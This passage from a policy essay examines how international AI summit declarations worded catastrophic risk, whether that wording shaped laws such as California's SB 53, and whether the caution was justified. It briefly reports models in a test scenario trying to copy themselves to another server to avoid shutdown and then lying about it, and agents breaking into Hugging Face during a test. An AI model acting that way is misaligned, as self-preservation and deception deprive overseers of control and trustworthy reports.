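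Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks in 2023, so the promise mattered more for companies that had not yet published one. It wasn't part of either negotiated text. The companies made it on 21 May 2024, a day before ministers issued their statement on severe risks, so the ministers' wording cannot have caused it. The companies' own wording may have had some effect, because they promised frameworks for "severe risks" and the frameworks they wrote mainly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

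The promise was specific enough for critics to allege a breach. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking it by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. The company disputed this. The Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm contains no commitment, so nobody could bring a similar complaint under it.

The Hiroshima code had a narrower effect. The G7 asked the OECD to collect reports from companies on how they were applying it, and 20 organisations had submitted one by April 2025. Those reports would not exist in that form without the code. It is harder to tell whether the companies behave differently, because they volunteered, described their own practices, and in several cases reported on commitments they had already made to the White House.

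### California's law on catastrophic risk

California has passed one of the most plainly worded laws on catastrophic AI risk, and no international text required it to. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, seven months after the Paris statement reduced the risks of AI to "information integrity". In the findings of *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature expressed concern that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic risks", including those from hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

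They also defined the term, which the governments at Bletchley had not done. A catastrophic risk in SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
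- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

California's threshold of fifty casualties is far below the millions of deaths in Chin's definition, so its law uses the word for much smaller disasters than writing on AI risk usually does. The low threshold makes the law usable, because a duty to report incidents only after a million deaths would come too late.

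Large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and submit risk summaries to the state for models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

None of the sources that SB 53's drafters named is a summit declaration. An early version of the bill (California Legislature, 2025) referred to a working group that Newsom had set up after vetoing SB 1047. The findings in the final law credit that group and the frameworks that companies had adopted voluntarily. The group published its conclusions in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for legislators, that the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working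 Group report". The analysis doesn't mention Bletchley, Seoul or Hiroshima.

International work on AI still influenced California's bill indirectly. The committee's analysis takes its three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. The analysis also draws on the AI Act, which contains the Bletchley and Hiroshima phrases. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors argued that its main requirement matched "voluntary commitments that companies have already made". Some of those commitments were made at the Seoul summit. The Bletchley summit may therefore have helped California more through the report commissioned there than through its warning of catastrophe.

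Domestic politics explains the rest fairly well. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had published an outline bill on frontier AI safety in September 2023, before the summit. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom stressed the lack of a comprehensive federal framework. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, also describe the law as filling a gap left by Congress. Singer was a lead writer of the California report, so he knows the process well but is not a neutral judge of its importance.

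California's legislators bargained over companies' duties much more than over the word "catastrophic". They kept the term "catastrophic risk" but dropped independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million and exempted companies with annual revenue of up to $500 million from the strictest rules. The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill by 37 votes to none.

SB 53 does allow international texts some influence. Large developers must explain their approach to incorporating "international standards" into their frameworks. The Governor of California (2025) listed this requirement first in his summary of the law. State officials must also consider guidance from international bodies when they recommend changes to the law's main definitions. A technical standard could enter California law this way, but a summit declaration would usually be too vague to count as one.

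### Governments that signed and changed course

Strong wording about AI risk does not seem to have held Britain or the United States to a steady policy. Two months before Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, its deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kraus reports that by 2025 the government was still delaying AI legislation while it published a plan for AI opportunities. In November 2026 the prime minister still wanted international principles to come before a British bill.

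President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety after taking office in January 2025. The EU endorsed the Bletchley text too, and in 2026 it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to Tanner and colleagues. Those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and policing, so the delay weakens protection against present harms more than against catastrophic ones.

None of these governments broke the Bletchley Declaration. They had agreed that catastrophic harm was possible and that they would cooperate to understand it, and a government can delay a bill or revoke an order without contradicting either statement.

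Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even if the texts they sign are nonbinding. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty doesn't excuse inaction on grave threats. If a court agreed, a government's signature on a text that calls the risk "catastrophic" might become evidence that it knew of the danger. That would give the wording a force its drafters never intended, but so far this is only a scholarly argument.

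### Governments sign what they already plan to do

Even when a government signs a text and has a matching policy, the signature may not have caused the policy. Governments help write these texts, and they are most comfortable with promises they already planned to keep.

Suppose 20 countries sign a declaration and 20 similar countries do not. Two years later, 12 signatories (60%) and two non-signatories (10%) have a safety institute, so the declaration seems to have raised the rate by 50 percentage points. Now suppose that ten of those 12 signatories had funded their institutes before signing. Among the countries with no earlier plans, two of ten signatories (20%) and two of 20 non-signatories (10%) created one. The gap falls to 10 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

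Researchers have argued over the same problem with binding agreements. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that countries that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments were less likely to restrict them. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, accounted for the conditions that lead countries to accept the rule, and much of the effect disappeared. Simmons and a colleague replied with a different method and still found an effect. Since the effect of a binding rule is this hard to isolate even with decades of data, a clear estimate for four AI summits is unlikely.

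Some kinds of evidence partly address this problem. Distinctive wording that appears first in an international text and later in a national law shows that the law's drafters copied it, though they may only have wanted a convenient phrase. Drafters can also say which sources they used, as the Californian committee did. A cluster of actions just before an agreed deadline also suggests that the text had an influence, because general enthusiasm for AI safety would not easily explain the timing.

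Isolating the effect of risk wording would require texts that ask governments for the same things but describe the danger differently. The Seoul texts come closest, but they differ in too many other ways. Events since then give little support to the idea that wording changes policy, because California and New York both passed laws on frontier AI while the summit texts were getting softer.

### How strong the evidence is

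| Case | Influence of the text or promise | Influence of its risk wording |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definition in EU and American law | Well shown, with some influence in the other direction | None, since the definition names no risk |
| Bletchley and Hiroshima phrases in the AI Act | Well shown | Well shown for the list of risks, absent for the duties themselves |
| Company safety frameworks after Seoul | Well shown for companies that published just before the deadline | Plausible, because "severe risks" set their subject |
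| Company reports under the Hiroshima code | Well shown for the reports, unknown for conduct | Plausible for what companies report on |
| Safety institutes | Plausible for the later ones, absent for the British and American ones | No sign of any |
| SB 53 | Plausible through the expert report and company promises | Absent as a direct source |
| British and American policy since 2025 | Little sign that it held either government to its course | Absent |

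"Absent" in the table means the public record shows no influence. A minister may have read the word "catastrophic" in a briefing and approved a larger budget because of it, and no statute or committee report would show this.

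## Was the cautious wording deliberate, and was it right?

The French hosts of the Paris summit left catastrophic risk out of their statement on purpose. For most of the other texts, it is harder to tell whether a drafter chose the mild wording, a delegation insisted on it, or nobody raised the subject. Whether the caution was right may depend on when a text was written, since an argument that justifies it in a text from 2019 may not justify it in one from late 2026.

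### Hedge, remnant or silence

A mild sentence about AI risk can come about in three ways. A drafter may choose it as a hedge, knowing plainer wording is available. Delegations may bargain over a stronger sentence until only the mild one is left. Or nobody may raise the danger during drafting, so there is no stronger wording to soften.

The published wording looks the same in all three cases, so the evidence has to come from the drafting. A drafter's own account is the best evidence of a hedge. A mild first draft also suggests one if its drafters were using plainer words elsewhere at the time. Bargaining would show up as two successive drafts with the stronger phrase only in the first, ideally with a note of who objected. Silence is the hardest to prove because it requires a full set of drafts and proposals, none of which mentions the subject.

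People may also leave a danger out of a text because they think it is imaginary, or because they fear it and want more signatures. One organiser of a civil-society appeal for AI red lines explained that they had deliberately dropped the word "extinction" because most of the heads of state and organisations they wanted would not have signed. They wrote about losing meaningful human control instead, since that would come before most of the worst outcomes. No government negotiated that appeal, but a diplomat with the same fears would face the same choice.

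| Text | Evidence about the drafting | Most likely history |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, on control | The hosts had written "loss of control"; a leaked draft described systems seeking influence, and the final text does not | A hedge before the draft, then bargaining or ordinary editing |
| OECD principles, 2024 | Ministers received loss of control as the reason for a new clause and adopted the clause without the reason | A hedge or routine drafting |
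| General Assembly resolution 78/311 | It reuses the opening of the March 2024 resolution without the list of dangers | A deliberate cut, by the sponsor or in bargaining |
| Paris statement | The draft of 30 January was already silent, and the lead organiser had dismissed the risk in public | A deliberate choice by the host |
| G7 statement on AI for prosperity | The host chose prosperity as the subject, and other leaders had reasons to avoid a quarrel with Washington | A hedge or silence |
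| New Delhi declaration | One sentence closely follows a Bletchley sentence, with "security aspects" in place of "risks" | Probably deliberate, for an unknown motive |

The evidence that the cautious wording was deliberate is best for Paris, where the hosts had not overlooked existential risk. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls in his RUSI commentary that, from the opening address onwards, speakers told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a president who wanted to convey optimism and opportunity.

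The Paris wording may instead have resulted from compromise. Jessica Galissaire, who knows this kind of diplomacy, told Euronews (2025) that when so many countries draft a text together, looking for the smallest common denominator often produces "a very weak statement, or even platitudes". That probably explains the vague promises on jobs and energy. It explains the missing sentence on catastrophe less well, because the host had no wish to include one. The French government did not respond when Transformer asked about the draft.

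MacCarthy (2025) argues in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* that policymakers in 2023 adopted the "malleable" term "AI safety" because they were embarrassed to endorse science-fiction fears but afraid to dismiss them. The term could cover hacking and disinformation while also reassuring people who feared extinction. If he is right, the hedging began before anyone drafted the Bletchley Declaration. The theory is plausible, but MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, cites no draft or official to support it.

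### The case for caution

A declaration about frontier AI needs the support of the governments that can do something about the technology. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but neither signed the firmer call of September 2026. If one adjective would stop either country from signing, a drafter who is very afraid of AI has more reason to drop it than one who isn't.

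Governments can also lose credibility. If a minister warns of a catastrophe that doesn't come, people will be less likely to listen to the next warning, even if it is about a pandemic. Bouverot said before the Paris summit that she wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. That is a reasonable rule for a text that dozens of governments sign, and in early 2025 there was no consensus that people might lose control of AI.

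In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and doubt the catastrophic scenarios themselves. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish inventing better methods from the much slower work of building products and getting hospitals, firms and ministries to use them. They expect adoption to take decades, which would give people time to find and fix failures. On this view, a declaration that treats AI as a possible successor species misdescribes the technology.

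Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that governments that believe AI could end civilisation may want to confine it to a few trusted companies or states, which they think would make society more fragile. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which Swoboda and colleagues discuss, made the related argument that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Some developing countries have a similar worry, that they will lose access to AI.

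The victims of present harms are easy to find. Many of the harms that the UN's scientific panel described in July 2026 fall disproportionately on people who are already disadvantaged, according to UN News (2026). In London on the first day of the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked whether it is not existential for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. In *Expert Comment*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called the Paris declaration a "welcome shift" away from a rhetoric of existential threats.

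Governments may also get more done with mild wording. MacCarthy points out that the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in late 2024. The testers needed only a list of abilities to look for, not an agreed position on human extinction. For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts, who saw catastrophic risk as serious and urgent. The students concluded that governments could most easily cooperate in the near future on training, incident reports and shared lists of risks, none of which requires them to share sensitive details.

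Ó hÉigeartaigh, who takes catastrophic risk very seriously, made one of the better arguments for leaving it out of general declarations. He thought it would be a mistake to steer the New Delhi summit back towards Bletchley's goals, because he expected that mixing extreme risks, diversity and economic growth would set the different camps against each other and water down the results. He wanted a separate process for frontier safety, with its own experts, and thought Washington would object less to a narrower process.

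### How well those arguments hold up

The distraction argument is weaker than its popularity suggests. Swoboda and colleagues break it into steps and find that several lack support. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the growth then alarmed people. More investment could also pay for work on present and future harms. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, so the paper isn't neutral. Still, critics would have to show that talk of extinction took attention or money away from somebody, and Swoboda and colleagues find no such evidence for the investment claim.

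The hosts of the Paris summit dropped catastrophic risk, but Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of current harms "notably muted" as well. If discussion of catastrophic risk had been crowding out present harms, dropping it should have made room for them.

MacCarthy's position also supports the Paris statement less than his title suggests. He rejects warnings about runaway AI and extinction, but his list of "real and urgent" risks includes amateurs making chemical or biological weapons, and a successful biological weapon could kill millions of people. The Paris statement did not mention that risk either.

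The fear that alarm leads to harsh restrictions has some basis, but the Bletchley governments showed one way to limit it. They used the word "catastrophic" in their declaration, but also recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation (*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*). A country worried about access could ask for a sentence like that instead of asking for the warning to be removed.

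Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is harder to answer. Rapid progress in AI doesn't refute it, because they mainly dispute how fast society will adopt AI. But some dangers can arise before institutions such as hospitals or ministries adopt the systems involved. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, for example, did so during a company's test.

### The case against caution

Governments routinely plan for disasters that they consider unlikely. Druzin and colleagues give the example of nuclear war, which people take very seriously even though they assume the chance is not extremely high. They also recall the climate talks of 1991, when the evidence that people were warming the planet was less robust than it is today. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, speaking for small island states, refused to wait for conclusive proof, saying, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

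The comparison is imperfect because Van Lierop's audience had measurements of rising carbon dioxide, whereas nobody has a comparable way to measure loss of control. But his point was about timing, and it applies to any harm that people can't undo.

A second complaint is that officials can't easily work on a risk their governments have declined to name, because a ministry needs a mandate before it can ask for money or staff. For example, the Seoul plan for risk thresholds disappeared once the French hosts stopped writing about severe risks. The complaint is weaker as a general rule, because California legislated on catastrophic risk after the wording of the summit texts had softened.

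Omission can also mislead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects some of the opinions that a reader of the Paris or New Delhi text would never guess at:

- In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.
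- Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20% that year.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%.

The paper argues for a treaty against superintelligence, and its figures were chosen to support that case. Most respondents to the survey put the chance below 10%, and the question assumed that AI would surpass people at everything. This evidence doesn't give governments a number to adopt, but it does show that a document that omits the subject misrepresents the field, as would one that predicted extinction.

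Leaving catastrophic risk out of a joint text can even misrepresent the views of the governments that sign it. Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary at the time of the Paris summit, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Someone who read only the joint texts of 2025 and 2026 might conclude that ministers had looked into the danger and found nothing.

A defender of caution can reply that people read expert reports, not communiqués, to find out what scientists think. That is a fair reply for specialists, but it is less convincing for an official in a small foreign ministry, who has to know what the government has signed and may never open a long safety report.

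### Does international law require plainer words?

Druzin and two fellow lawyers argue for a legal duty, starting from the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Governments set out the principle for environmental damage in the 1992 Rio Declaration. The lawyers argue that treaties and courts have since extended it to public health and dangerous technologies, making it a general principle of international law. They then combine it with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them. Human rights courts can already hear complaints under that right, while another tribunal with jurisdiction over AI risk may be hard to find.

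Several of these steps are open to dispute, as their footnotes show. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law. Some scholars confine it to the environment. Lawyers disagree about whether it requires governments to act or merely permits them to. The most demanding version would make developers prove that their products are safe, but the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a 2010 case about pulp mills.

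Opponents of AI regulation often cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that a strong precautionary principle paralyses governments because it forbids both action and inaction. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein proposed an exception, the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. Loss of control over AI fits that description rather well.

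Even if the duty exists, it concerns what governments do. A state could regulate AI strictly at home or do nothing, whatever the wording of the declaration it signs. Two cases the lawyers cite are more relevant to wording. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania for failing to evaluate certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public about them. In the *MOX Plant* case (2001), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that prudence required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear plant. Governments can hardly inform people, or each other, about a danger they have agreed not to mention. But neither court was considering a declaration, and a government could meet both duties by publishing a good technical report.

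Trade law also bears on Bouverot's wish to work from scientific consensus, because it has long left governments free to act on a contested danger before scientists agree. In rulings on asbestos and on hormones in beef, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges held that a government may act in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. The rulings protect governments that choose to act, but impose no duty to warn anyone.

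### What a strong sentence would have to achieve

One meaning of "risk" that Kasirzadeh distinguishes is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its cost. In her example, a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. She warns that such calculations are unreliable for events without precedent. Still, they can show where two sides disagree.

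Suppose a drafter is choosing between a strong sentence about AI catastrophe and a mild one. All the numbers here are invented. The catastrophe would kill 10 million people. The strong sentence has a 2% chance of provoking restrictions that delay useful medical AI, and the delay would cause 10,000 deaths. The expected number of deaths from using the strong sentence is therefore 0.02 × 10,000 = 200.

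Its expected benefit depends on how likely the catastrophe is and on how much the sentence changes that likelihood:

expected deaths avoided = probability of catastrophe × share of that probability removed × 10,000,000

| Probability of catastrophe | Effect of the strong sentence on it | Expected deaths avoided | Expected deaths caused by restrictions | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Cuts it by 1 part in 1,000 | 100 | 200 | Mild |
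| 1% | Cuts it by 1 part in 100 | 1,000 | 200 | Strong |
| 10% | Cuts it by 1 part in 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | Strong |
| 10% | None | 0 | 200 | Mild |
| 10% | Raises it by 1 part in 1,000 | −1,000 | 200 | Mild |

The better wording depends on both the probability of catastrophe, in the first column, and the effect of the strong sentence, in the second. People usually argue about the probability, and raising it from 1% to 10% does reverse the answer in the first row. But if the strong sentence would change nothing, the mild version is better however likely the catastrophe is. If it would drive away a government whose help is essential, it would make the catastrophe more likely, and a higher probability is then a reason for mild wording. Two drafters who agree about the danger can therefore choose different words because they expect the strong sentence to have different effects.

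At a probability of 1%, the strong sentence breaks even if it reduces the danger by 1 part in 500. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people instead, the figure drops to 1 part in 400,000. No study could detect or rule out an effect that small. The same calculation would justify almost any gesture, including gestures that contradict each other, so it isn't a decisive reason to use the strong sentence, though some advocates would treat it as one.

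The drafter's third option is to record that experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Such a sentence gives much less support to harsh restrictions. If it cut the expected harm from 200 deaths to 20, it would break even at 1 part in 5,000, assuming the original 10 million deaths. It would also be accurate and harder for a sceptical government to refuse.

### The verdict changes with the date

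In May 2019, OECD ministers wrote that the implications of future AI might be hard to foresee. That was about right, because they had little to go on except arguments about systems that nobody knew how to build. It would be unfair to blame them for mild wording in light of the incidents of 2026.

In November 2023 the case still rested mostly on argument, but hundreds of prominent people had signed a statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A government could then have defended either the Bletchley sentence or a milder one. It would be hindsight to credit the Bletchley signatories with foreseeing the break-in at Hugging Face, or to call them alarmist because 2024 and 2025 passed without a disaster. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% over several decades still expects most years to pass without one.

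The Paris wording is harder to judge. Transformer objected at the time that evidence of misaligned and deceptive behaviour was mounting. Two months earlier, the testing group Apollo Research had reported that leading models, threatened with shutdown in a fictional scenario built by researchers, sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server and then lied about it. The attempts failed. "No evidence" was still not a fair description, though "weak and disputed evidence" would have been. The hosts could reasonably leave out extinction, but accuracy is a weaker defence for leaving out even the disagreement among experts, which the International AI Safety Report had set out a few days earlier.

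Scientific caution can't justify the wording of the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. Governments left out the word "risk" altogether, though nobody disputes that AI carries risks such as fraud and discrimination. That leaves the tactical defence that mild wording attracted more signatures, which is weaker because the signatories promised nothing binding. Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice to keep frontier safety out of broad summits supports the organisers a little, but it depended on a separate process for frontier safety, and governments did not create a comparable one that spring.

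By autumn 2026, that year's incidents had changed the argument about evidence for loss of control, but had done much less to change the argument about evidence for extinction. On 7 September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Turk, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity" and asked for "cast iron guarantees" on safety, according to Reuters (2026). His office mostly deals with present harms, and he evidently did not think that warning about future risks would betray the people suffering from those harms.

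Turk was speaking for himself, and a government that doubts AI will cause extinction can still reasonably refuse to sign a text that mentions it. The milder claim, that capable AI systems can get past the people who are supposed to control them, no longer depends on a forecast. Governments may have diplomatic reasons to leave this claim out of a text on frontier AI, such as a slow timetable or a partner they need to keep, but they can no longer say that the evidence requires them to leave it out.
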